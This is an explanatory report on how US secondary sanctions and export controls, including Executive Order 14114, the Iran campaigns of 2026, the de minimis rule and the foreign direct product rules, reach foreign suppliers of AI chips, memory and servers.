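# Secondary sanctions and export controls on AI hardware: how governments try to reach suppliers in third countries

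## Background: sanctions, export controls and the companies that supply AI hardware

Secondary sanctions and export controls are legal tools that governments use to restrict trade with another country. Both can reach third-country suppliers, which are companies that make, sell or host the restricted goods but are based in neither the state imposing the restriction nor the state it targets. These suppliers are especially important in artificial intelligence (AI) because they provide most of the hardware. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. It has used secondary sanctions mainly against Iran and Russia, and the European Union has built some comparable tools into its own sanctions on Russia.

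### One server, from design to data centre

An AI server is a computer built around several AI chips, also called accelerators, which do the many matrix multiplications that AI models need. A server that uses Blackwell, a recent chip from the California company Nvidia, goes through seven steps before anyone trains a model on it.

Nvidia designs the chip but owns no factories. Its main competitors in design are also American. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) names AMD and Broadcom, which designs chips jointly with large data-centre operators such as Google. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators at about 86%. The research group Epoch AI gives a lower figure, over 60% of the world's AI computing power, probably because it also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

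The design then goes as a file to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced chips, this is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). According to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), TSMC had 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's Samsung 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, put TSMC's share at 73% in the same quarter, and Lahiri's *What Is Going On With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* reported Counterpoint's third-quarter figure as 75%. These shares cover chips of every kind, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 study, and TSMC's Arizona plant now also makes Blackwell chips.

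Foundries depend on a few toolmakers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet scanners, the machines that print the finest circuits. By Akimitsu's count, five firms sell 70% of all chipmaking equipment and three sell 74% of chip-design software. American companies are prominent in both groups, which matters a great deal for the law.

A fast processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies packaged beside the processor, and *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) treats its capacity and yield as no less important than the processor itself. Three firms make essentially all of it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 (down from 64%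 a year earlier), Samsung had 33% and Micron had 18%. These shares add up to 101% because of rounding. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. Micron is American but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. No Chinese firm appears in the HBM figures, but China's CXMT already has 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the kind of memory used to build HBM.

The next step is packaging, which joins the processor and its memory in a single unit. Packaging was once a cheap final step, but it now helps determine how fast data moves inside the unit, how much power it draws and how many expensive parts are scrapped. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of the advanced packaging that AI chips require at 90%. Simpler work often goes to outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs). The largest, ASE, is Taiwanese, like TSMC.

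Contract manufacturers then mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers and racks. The biggest is Taiwan's Hon Hai (Foxconn), with roughly 40% of the world market for AI servers, Focus Taiwan (2026) reported in March. Its main rivals, Quanta, Wiwynn and Inventec, are also Taiwanese. These manufacturers sell some servers directly to data-centre operators and make others for brands such as China's Lenovo and the American companies Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Super Micro. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), of the research firm IDC, found that direct sales by contract manufacturers fell to 50.2% of server revenue in the first quarter of 2026, from 64.1% a year before, because the brands had won more of the AI business. Carpinelli and colleagues call assembly much harder to trace than the earlier steps. A server has thousands of components, and the plants are spread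 over Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

A large buyer may deal directly with Nvidia or a server builder, while others go through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, count only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, all of them American. Distributors rarely sell to the final customer. They usually sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and scattered around the world.

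The last step is the data centre. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Much of what the American companies own may also be outside the United States, since they build data centres worldwide and the country has only about half of global data-centre capacity for AI and other uses.

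### What a border control would miss

Suppose the United States controlled only what leaves its own territory. The table sets out what it would catch.

| Step | Where the work mostly happens | What a control on exports from US soil would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States | Design files that go to a foreign foundry |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, South Korea, some in Arizona | Chips that leave Arizona |
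| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | Very little |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | Very little |
| Server assembly | Asia, Mexico, United States | Servers from US plants |
| Distribution | Worldwide | The first sale out of the country, but no later resale |
| Data centre | About half in the United States | Nothing when a foreign customer rents the chips remotely |

A server can go from a factory in Taiwan to a reseller in Singapore, then to a data centre in Malaysia and possibly on to Shenzhen, without passing through the United States. Only the design files must leave the United States, and blocking them would stop production for everyone, including Nvidia's American customers.

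Other governments also control only part of the supply chain. The Netherlands can restrict exports of ASML's scanners but not of finished chips, and South Korea can restrict memory but not processors. Akimitsu observes that foreign firms control several of the most concentrated steps, beyond the reach of US competition law, which leaves export controls and industrial policy as the means of contesting them. Concentration helps a government that can bind foreign firms, because one toolmaker, one foundry and three memory makers are few enough to deal with individually, but resellers are too numerous for that.

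### Sanctions, export controls and the difference between them

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to persons and transactions within the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. For the United States, that covers its citizens and residents, its companies, anyone on its soil and, in practice, many dollar payments, because these usually clear through a bank in New York. A Malaysian reseller that pays a sanctioned firm in dollars can therefore violate primary sanctions, but it generally does not if it pays in ringgit and no American is involved in the deal.

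Secondary sanctions are penalties, usually loss of access to a market or its banks, that a state threatens against foreigners for dealings outside its jurisdiction. For example, if a reseller pays in ringgit and breaks no American law, the US Treasury can still warn the reseller's bank that it will lose its accounts with American banks if it keeps handling such payments. The bank is free to continue and accept the loss, but few banks do.

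An export control restricts goods by requiring a seller to get a licence, which is official permission for a particular transaction, before a controlled item goes to certain destinations, users or uses. The US rules for civilian goods with military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover reexports and in-country transfers as well as shipments out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian reseller sends its servers to China. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, as when the reseller hands the servers to a different company in Kuala Lumpur. Either can require a US licence, even if the buyer and the seller have never had an American employee or bank account.

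Governments that use export controls claim jurisdiction over an item wherever it goes, whereas those that use secondary sanctions claim no jurisdiction and instead threaten foreigners with exclusion. US agencies sum up their position on exports as "the law follows the goods", which Avellar and Grunewald quote to explain why foreign resellers are liable under the EAR. A reseller that ships controlled servers to China without a required licence commits an offence, and the United States can fine it or seek the extradition of its managers. Jurisdiction is harder to exercise in practice, because investigators tracing chips through a foreign company may need to see its records and inspect its warehouse, and they usually need help from the company's government to do so.

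The two tools also fail in different circumstances. A secondary sanction works only on a company that needs the American market or an American bank, so a small trading firm that needs neither can ignore it. An export control requires a legal link between the item and the United States, either because the item came from there or because American parts or technology went into it. A supplier that could do without American technology would escape most US export controls. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues more broadly that US jurisdiction abroad rests on technological superiority and would shrink with it.

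The US Entity List blurs the line between export controls and sanctions. It is legally an export control, under which nobody may supply items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to the parties it names without a licence. But for a foreign chipmaker that cannot run its factory without American tools, being listed is much like being sanctioned. Even the prospect of being listed can change how such a company treats customers it is legally free to serve.

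### Who runs the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers the EAR, decides on licences and can impose civil penalties on its own. BIS is small for its task, and Avellar and Grunewald think that even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would not fully meet its needs. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs both kinds of financial sanctions. The Justice Department brings the criminal cases, including those that depend on extradition.

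The European Union has no single counterpart to OFAC or BIS. The European Commission proposes sanctions, and the Council, where the member governments sit, adopts them by unanimous vote. The Commission then issues guidance and monitors how member states apply them. National authorities issue licences and impose penalties, so a Dutch exporter answers to the Dutch government.

### From CoCom to the chip controls

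In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on which exports to withhold from the Soviet bloc. Each government then restricted its own exporters, so the United States could often leave foreign firms to their own governments.

The United States and its European allies disagreed over a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union so that it also covered foreign subsidiaries of American companies and foreign firms that used American technology under licence. Britain and France told their companies to deliver the equipment anyway. Reagan lifted the ban that November.

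CoCom closed in 1994. Two years later Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act and the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act. Helms-Burton allowed lawsuits and visa bans against foreigners who profited from property confiscated by Cuba. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act was a secondary sanction in the full sense, and threatened to sanction foreign companies that invested in either country's oil industry. The European Union responded with a blocking law, which forbids European firms to comply with the foreign laws it lists.

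In 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. BIS blocked this in 2020 with a new version of the foreign direct product rule, which brings foreign-made items under the Export Administration Regulations when they derive from American technology, software or equipment. TSMC stopped its shipments to Huawei that September. On 7 October 2022 BIS used the same type of rule to control advanced chips for China as a whole, and it also tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. Most later controls on AI hardware build on those rules.

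### The order of the work

A government that wants to bind a supplier abroad can either threaten to exclude the supplier from its economy or claim jurisdiction over the item being sold. If it claims jurisdiction, it must decide which foreign-made chips, memory, foundry work and machine tools its law covers. It then names the companies that may not buy, licenses other sales by destination, and decides how to treat customers who rent chips in another country without taking delivery. The European Union takes a narrower view of its own jurisdiction and has had to find other methods. Much of the daily work falls to sellers, who screen their customers, and to investigators, who look for chips that evaded the controls. Another government may order the same supplier to do the opposite. Evidence on whether the target got fewer chips, and how much the measures harmed everyone else, takes years to build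 up.

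## Threatening foreign companies and banks with exclusion: US secondary sanctions

A US secondary sanctions programme usually begins with an executive order, a presidential directive with the force of law. The order describes conduct abroad, such as handling payments for Russian arms makers. If the Treasury finds that a foreign bank has engaged in that conduct, it can restrict or end the bank's access to the American financial system. The Treasury normally consults the State Department, but it does not need a conviction in court.

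### Correspondent accounts and why banks obey

Much of the threat depends on correspondent accounts, which one bank holds at another to make payments in a country or currency in which it does not operate. Suppose a Turkish company owes a Taiwanese server maker $1 million. The company's bank in Istanbul has a dollar account at a New York bank and tells that bank to send $1 million from it to the Taiwanese company's bank. If OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, orders the New York bank to close the account, the Istanbul bank must find another foreign bank to send its dollars. That bank may refuse for fear of losing its own account.

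OFAC can forbid American banks to open or keep correspondent accounts for a foreign bank, or allow the accounts only under strict conditions. Its heavier penalty is blocking, which freezes any property the foreign bank has in the United States or in American hands and forbids Americans to deal with the bank. Blocking extends automatically to any company in which blocked parties own 50% or more. Companies that aren't banks have no correspondent accounts, so OFAC generally blocks them. A blocked chip distributor cannot buy from an American manufacturer, and most foreign banks will not want it as a customer.

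Kenyon, in *Secondary Sanctions*, describes the result as a choice between doing business with the sanctioned party and doing business with Americans. For most banks this is an easy choice. A bank might earn $2 million a year from Russian importers and $200 million from business that requires dollars. If it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that OFAC will cut it off, it should expect to lose money by keeping the Russian customers. But a small bank that earns $2 million from Russia and only $1 million from dollar business would earn more by keeping its Russian customers, even if it were certain to be cut off.

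### Russia: Executive Order 14114

President Biden signed Executive Order 14114 on 22 December 2023. It added a section on foreign banks to an earlier Russia order, Executive Order 14024. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to the Russian Federation's Harmful Activities* (2023), the Treasury can penalise a foreign bank that has done either of the following:

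- conducted or facilitated a significant transaction for anyone the United States has sanctioned for operating in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sectors
- conducted or facilitated a significant transaction, or provided any service, involving Russia's "military-industrial base", which includes helping to supply Russia with items on a Treasury list.

The order gives banks little room for a defence. It does not require that a bank knew what it was handling, and the word "significant" applies to transactions but not to services. OFAC judges significance case by case, on what a Mondaq article about a later Cuba order describes as the totality of the circumstances. The Treasury need not warn a bank before acting against it. The order also covers many businesses not usually called banks, including insurers, credit card operators and dealers in precious metals.

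On the same day, OFAC published the list of items, which covers much of what a country needs to make its own electronics. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 11(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14024* (2023) includes chipmaking equipment, silicon wafers, bare circuit boards, test equipment such as oscilloscopes, and photoresist, the light-sensitive material used to print circuits on wafers. Finished chips are not on the list, but a bank that finances chips for a Russian missile maker still risks sanctions because the buyer works in the defence sector.

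At first, the term "military-industrial base" covered the five sectors and, in some cases, people who helped to supply the listed items, according to the law firm Akin Gump. Foreign banks could therefore still serve many Russians whom the United States had sanctioned for other reasons (Koning, 2024). On 12 June 2024, OFAC widened the term to include everyone blocked under Executive Order 14024 (OFAC, 2024).

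The change had a large effect on ordinary trade because the blocked parties include major Russian banks. For example, a Chinese company might sell laptops to a Russian shop that pays through VTB, a large Russian bank that the United States blocked in 2022. In early 2024 the Chinese company's bank ran little risk under the new order if it accepted the payment. After 12 June the bank could lose its dollar accounts for accepting it, even though nobody in the deal had anything to do with weapons. OFAC left exceptions for food, agriculture, medicine, energy and telecommunications.

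OFAC also recommended that foreign banks do much of the investigating, by sending questionnaires to customers who trade in the listed items and obtaining signed statements from risky customers that they do no business with the military-industrial base. Its example of a higher-risk customer was a microelectronics exporter that was founded in March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and received repeated transfers from possible offshore shell companies. Its lower-risk example was a household goods company in a G7 country that had used the same bank for 20 years and had never traded with Russia.

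The Treasury can also sanction the suppliers themselves. Ten days before Biden signed the order, it sanctioned companies and people in several countries for supplying Russia's military industry. According to the Treasury's *Treasury Imposes Sanctions on More Than 150 Individuals and Entities* (2023), one Turkish company had sent hundreds of shipments of high-priority items to Russian manufacturers. Mondaq reported that the seven Turkish targets included suppliers of integrated circuits, diodes and transistors. These suppliers traded electronics rather than making chips.

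### Iran: the campaigns of 2026

The main Iran order, Executive Order 13902 of January 2020, targets sectors of Iran's economy. Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) explains that OFAC can block anyone who operates in a listed sector, and anyone who materially assists such people or does significant business with them. OFAC can also restrict the correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions involving a listed sector. This knowledge requirement gives banks some protection that they lack under the Russia order.

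The order originally covered construction, mining, manufacturing and textiles, and the Treasury later added finance, petroleum and petrochemicals. On 24 August 2026 it added technology, digital assets, gold, aviation and shipping. Orrick regards the additions mainly as a signal of what OFAC plans to enforce, since OFAC already had wide powers over trade with Iran. But OFAC can now list a company for operating in one of these sectors without showing any other link to sanctioned activity. In principle, it could block a foreign distributor for significant sales of AI servers to an Iranian technology company.

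The new sectors were part of Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced about six months into the US war with Iran. An earlier campaign, Economic Fury, included action in April against more than two dozen people, companies and ships in one oil-smuggling network, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). The US Treasury says Economic Fury disrupted billions of dollars in projected oil revenue and led to the freezing of nearly half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency.

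In August and September the Treasury moved against three foreign banks, starting with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) business of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank. The Treasury said that the bank's five UAE branches had processed about $1.8 billion between January 2024 and June 2026 for 103 companies with possible links to Iran's "shadow banking" networks, which move money abroad through front companies. On 28 August its financial crimes unit, FinCEN, proposed closing the branches' correspondent accounts under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, an anti-money-laundering law. American banks would also have to guard against payments from the branches routed through other foreign banks. FinCEN must consult the public before it makes such a rule final, but Orrick notes that many banks named in earlier proposals closed before then.

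On 4 September OFAC blocked Golden Global Bank, a small Turkish investment bank (Shakil, Lawder and Shalal, 2026, *US sanctions Turkish bank, two subsidiaries in latest pressure on Iran*). OFAC's legal ground was that the bank, though based in Turkey, operated in the financial sector of the Iranian economy. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*, its founders set it up to bring Iranian oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money changers could turn it into cash and gold. Other foreign banks that knowingly handle significant transactions for Golden Global now risk losing their own correspondent accounts.

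The designation of VTB on 14 September was different because the bank had little American business left to lose. The United States had already sanctioned it over Russia in 2022 and 2025. The Kyiv Independent's *US slaps new penalties on Russia's VTB Bank over Iran sanctions evasion* reported that the United States designated VTB this time for opening offices in Iran and helping to transfer billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. VTB had also set up a way to settle trade in roubles and rials, according to Israel National News' *US sanctions Russian banking giant over ties to Iran*, and such payments do not need a correspondent account in New York.

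The designation mainly affects banks in other countries that still deal with VTB. OFAC's *Iran-related Designation; Issuance of Amended Venezuela-related General License and Frequently Asked Question* (2026) adds a Tehran address, a reference to Executive Order 13902 and the words "Subject to Secondary Sanctions" to VTB's sanctions list entry, which already warned of secondary sanctions under the Russia order. A bank in Dubai or Shanghai that works with VTB can now face penalties under either the Russia or the Iran programme, and the Treasury told such banks to end the relationship immediately.

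In November, OFAC also sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and individuals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran's Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026). On the same day, FinCEN said it had identified about $14.7 billion in possible shadow-banking money between January 2025 and August 2026. JNS's *US government sanctions more than two dozen people, entities* reports that the largest route carried $2.6 billion through banks in China to the UAE.

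China also buys the vast majority of Iran's exported oil, so Orrick thinks the campaign may depend on whether OFAC is willing to sanction large Chinese companies and banks. The three banks OFAC targeted in August and September were much easier choices, because Golden Global was small, the action against Banque Misr covered only five branches, and VTB was already largely shut out of the dollar system.

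### How banks reacted after December 2023

The Russia order is the best recent evidence of how foreign banks respond to such a threat. Researchers do not appear to have separated its effect from other influences on trade, so the evidence is mainly customs figures, interviews with bankers and traders, and reports from Russian companies.

Turkish banks reacted within weeks by halting all transactions with Russia for a month and no longer opening accounts for Russian customers, according to the finance blog Moneyness (2024), which also reported new restrictions at banks in the UAE. *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows* (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal) reports that Wally Adeyemo, then deputy treasury secretary, said the Treasury's data showed less money moving between Russia and Turkey, the UAE and Kazakhstan. Adeyemo was defending his own department's policy,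 however, and the report gives no figures for the decline.

Chinese banks responded differently depending on their size. BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's research institute, found from media reports that by the spring of 2024 many Chinese banks, including the very large ICBC, had stopped accepting even yuan payments from Russian companies, while small banks with no other international operations gained market share. One would expect this pattern if banks were weighing Russian business against their access to dollars. But Re:Russia (2024) reported that some small banks hesitated too.

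Chinese banks were returning about 80% of Russian yuan payments by mid-2024, according to Russian state-controlled media cited by the Kyiv Independent. The share of trade that stopped may have been smaller, because a company whose payment was returned could try another bank or send the money through a third country.

Trade figures give a better idea of what got through. The table combines Turkish exporters' data from bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions* (2024), Chinese customs data from South China Morning Post's *China's exporters, eager for Russia foothold, tread lightly*, half-year figures from The Moscow Times (2024), and Russian central bank data from Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's *Russia's weak spot*. Koning's figures come from an analysis of customs statistics by The Bell, a Russian news outlet.

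| Trade | Period | Change from a year earlier | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish exports to Russia | January 2024 | -30% or -39% | bne IntelliNews; Moneyness |
| Russian imports from Turkey | Early 2024 | -33.8% | Koning |
| Russian imports from Kazakhstan | Early 2024 | -24.5% | Koning |
| Chinese exports to Russia | March 2024 | -15.7% | South China Morning Post |
| Chinese exports to Russia | April 2024 | -13.6% | South China Morning Post |
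| Russian imports from China | First half of 2024 | Just over -1% | The Moscow Times |
| All Russian imports | January to August 2024 | About -8% | Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński |

The first row is uncertain because the dollar amounts that bne IntelliNews gives, $972 million in January 2023 and $551 million a year later, imply a fall of 43%, not 30%. All the figures still indicate a sharp drop in Turkish trade in the first month after the order.

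Chinese exports fell later and recovered faster. They were down by about 15% in March and April, but for the first half of the year they were almost level with 2023. Large companies also suffered less than small ones. Bankers said payments in "priority areas" were still going through smoothly, The Moscow Times reported, and Chinese technology exporters had less trouble than sellers of consumer goods.

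At their April 2024 meeting on interest rates, officials at Russia's central bank concluded that weak domestic demand did not explain the decline in imports. They linked it to payment problems, which all the bank's regional offices had reported. Re:Russia's account of that discussion is some of the stronger evidence that the banks' refusals reduced trade.

The disruptions to trade seem to have lasted for months rather than years. OSW, Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's think tank in Warsaw, found that they usually ended once traders had found new ways to pay, according to bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*. The extra cost lasted longer. In February 2025, the Valdai Discussion Club's *US Secondary Sanctions "Have Seriously Damaged" Russia-China Bilateral Cooperation* still described lost profits, higher prices and a search for "grey" payment schemes. This commentary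 has no measurements of its own, but a Russian forum has little reason to exaggerate the power of American threats.

GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership* is more sceptical, noting that large developing economies increased their trade with Russia after the threat. But much of its evidence concerns oil, gas and coal, and OFAC had exempted energy payments, so rising energy exports are weak evidence of whether banks obeyed the rest of the order.

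Banks changed their behaviour before OFAC penalised any of them. Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* quotes a source as saying that the true test would come when OFAC started listing foreign banks under its expanded authority. A threat that OFAC never carries out probably becomes less effective, and the Washington think tank CEPA later complained that American sanctions listings had slowed to "an inconsistent trickle". KSE (2025), a Ukrainian institute, judges the measures highly effective against Russia's suppliers but warns that only the United States uses them aggressively, so they depend on its willingness to continue.

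### Use against suppliers of AI hardware

The Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned any chip or memory supplier for selling AI chips to China. The Russia and Iran orders cover such sales only if the goods, the money or the customer is also linked to either country. For China, the United States has relied on export controls, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024).

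A president who wanted secondary sanctions on AI hardware would probably not need a new law. Executive Order 14114 rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president who declares a national emergency broad power over foreign transactions. The order's penalties are easy to reuse, and the 2026 Cuba order contains much the same ones. A China order could list AI accelerators and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in place of wafers and oscilloscopes, and threaten any bank that financed their sale to Chinese buyers without American approval. Congress has tended to work through export licensing instead. Of two bills from 2025, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported AI chips, and the GAIN AI Act would put American buyers ahead of customers in China.

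The best argument for such an order is that it could reach even a foreign company that had learned to make advanced memory without American tools, since the company would probably still need dollars and American customers. The order would also save investigators some work, because OFAC would need to show that a company or bank took part in a forbidden sale, but not which law covered each component.

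SK Hynix and TSMC are unusually vulnerable to such a threat because so much of their AI business depends on American chip designers. For the same reason, the United States could hardly carry it out. If OFAC blocked TSMC, Nvidia could not legally pay for its own chips, and the order would freeze TSMC's plant in Arizona. If OFAC blocked SK Hynix, American buyers would lose the largest HBM supplier, and Samsung and Micron would have to roughly double their output to replace it. Both companies know this, so threatening to block them fully would not be very credible.

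The United States has had to retreat from sanctions on a supplier that was hard to replace. In April 2018 OFAC blocked the Russian company Rusal, then the largest aluminium producer outside China. Aluminium prices jumped, and manufacturers in allied countries feared shortages. OFAC repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to end their contracts, then lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after Rusal's main owner, Oleg Deripaska, gave up control. TSMC would be harder to replace than Rusal, because aluminium buyers had other producers and buyers of the most advanced AI chips have almost none.

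OFAC could limit the damage with a general licence, a standing permission for certain transactions. For example, it might let Americans keep buying from TSMC while blocking one subsidiary or penalising a few executives. This would be a more credible threat than full blocking, but it would still anger a government whose help the United States needs to trace chips. It would also add little while both companies depend on American equipment, because export controls can already reach them. GIS Reports objects more broadly that frequent use of secondary sanctions puts America's financial leadership at risk.

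Resellers, small server builders and their banks are more realistic targets. The United States can do without any one of them, and a reseller that does not care about the American market may still depend on a bank that does. The evidence from Russia suggests that such a bank would often drop the customer before OFAC acted. It also suggests that some of the trade would move to small banks with no American business to lose, and that payments would continue for goods that the Chinese government considers a priority, which AI chips very likely are.

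## Deciding whether a foreign-made chip falls under US law

Unlike secondary sanctions, export controls apply to a foreign seller only if its goods are "subject to the EAR", the term BIS's *Part 734* uses for everything within the agency's jurisdiction. Goods that are subject to the EAR do not always need a licence. The same chip might need one for export to China but not to Germany, though the German buyer has to check the rules again before reselling it.

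An item is subject to the EAR if it came from or passed through the United States, contains enough controlled American content, or was made using American technology or tools.

### American origin and transit

The EAR cover every item on US soil, including goods in transit. A server built in Taiwan comes under US jurisdiction if it is transferred between planes in Alaska on the way to Mexico, even if nothing in it is American. The EAR also cover every item of US origin, wherever it is, so a chip made in Arizona is still covered after ten resales abroad.

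This test misses most AI hardware, because a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan is a foreign-made item even if Nvidia designed it.

### The de minimis rule

The second test is for foreign-made goods with American parts inside. Under the de minimis rule, these goods are subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of their value. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. BIS calculates the share as follows:

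**US share (%) = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made item × 100**

According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, "controlled" content means American parts that would need a licence, or an exception from one, to go to the product's final destination. The controlled share can therefore depend on the destination. Suppose a Malaysian company sells a circuit-board tester for $20,000. It contains $3,600 of American chips that would need a licence for China and $2,000 of ordinary American parts that would not. If the tester is going to China, the share is 3,600 ÷ 20,000, or 18%, and the tester is not subject to the EAR under this rule. If it is going to North Korea, the ordinary parts count as well, and the share rises to 5,600 ÷ 20,000, or 28%, which is above the 10% limit.

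For some goods the de minimis limit is zero. A single American chip can bring certain chipmaking tools bound for China under the EAR. The limit is also zero for high-performance computers that contain certain controlled American chips and are bound for any of a group of countries that includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) describes a recent addition, the rule of 19 November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies. A reseller that knows a server is going to such a data centre cannot rely on the de minimis rule, however small the American share.

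The de minimis rule is a poor way to control AI chips because, for hardware, it counts only American parts and the software supplied with them. Nvidia's design may account for much of the price of an H100, one of its data-centre chips, but the rule does not count that design towards the American share of a chip made in Taiwan with Korean memory.

### The foreign direct product rules

The third test can cover goods with no American parts, because it depends on how the maker produced them. Section 734.9 of the EAR contains the foreign direct product rules. Each rule has a product scope, which defines the goods and their link to American technology, and a destination or end-user scope, which defines where the goods must be going, what they are for or who must be involved in the deal. An item must meet both scopes of the same rule.

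A foreign-made item can be linked to American technology in two ways. It may be the direct product of listed US technology or software, as when an engineer lays out a chip with American design software. It may also come from a plant that is itself a direct product of US technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so a single machine can create the link.

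A machine used to make a chip can bring that chip under US law even if the machine was made outside the United States. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, warns Japanese manufacturers that a Japanese machine counts if its maker built it using listed American technology. The lists are long and include technology that BIS controls so lightly that it can go to most countries without a licence.

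For most of the newer rules, the second half depends on knowledge. Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge of a fact if it actually knows it or is aware that it is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from warning signs the seller ignored. The table shows the rules that matter most for AI hardware and for the sanctioned countries discussed earlier.

| Rule | Foreign-made goods it covers, if made with listed US technology or tools | Destination, use or party |
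|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | AI chips and computers above set performance levels | Anywhere in the world |
| Supercomputer | Any item | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Entity List, footnote 1 | Any item | Deals that involve a company with this footnote, mainly the Huawei group |
| Entity List, footnote 4 | Any item | Deals that involve a company with this footnote, for advanced computing and supercomputers |
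| Russia and Belarus | Anything on the US control list, plus some ordinary goods | Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea |
| Iran | Most of the control list, plus some ordinary goods | Iran or its government |

Other rules cover military goods, spacecraft and chipmaking tools. Hamamoto counted eleven rules in October 2026, but the November rule removed the one for AI model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

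### What a footnote adds

An ordinary Entity List entry restricts only the supply of items already subject to the EAR. A footnote on the entry extends the EAR to many more foreign-made goods when the listed company is involved.

For example, a Taiwanese factory might use American etching machines to make a simple controller chip for household appliances. The chip has no American parts and is far too slow to count as an AI chip. The factory can sell it without a US licence to a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List, and generally to one with an ordinary entry. If the buyer's entry has footnote 1 or 4, the same chip is subject to the EAR and needs a licence.

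The rule also applies when the listed company is not the buyer. The factory needs a licence to sell the controllers to a Vietnamese assembler if it knows that the assembler will put them into equipment ordered by Huawei. According to Hamamoto, BIS introduced footnote 1 in 2020 and applied footnote 4 to 28 Chinese entities in October 2022. Hamamoto also cites a $300 million settlement over ordinary hard disk drives.

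### Measuring a chip

The advanced computing rule covers fewer kinds of goods, but it covers them everywhere. Whether a processor qualifies depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which combines its speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is one multiplication and one addition, the basic step in multiplying matrices. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, so the advertised speed already includes the 2 in the formula, and TPP is that speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

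The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. At 16 bits it is half as fast, which gives almost the same TPP. These speeds are for dense matrices, as the rule requires, so they exclude the doubled speeds Nvidia also advertises for matrices in which the chip can skip many zeros.

The rule also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. (The area excludes parts made with older types of transistor.) The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. BIS sorts processors into two control categories:

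| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
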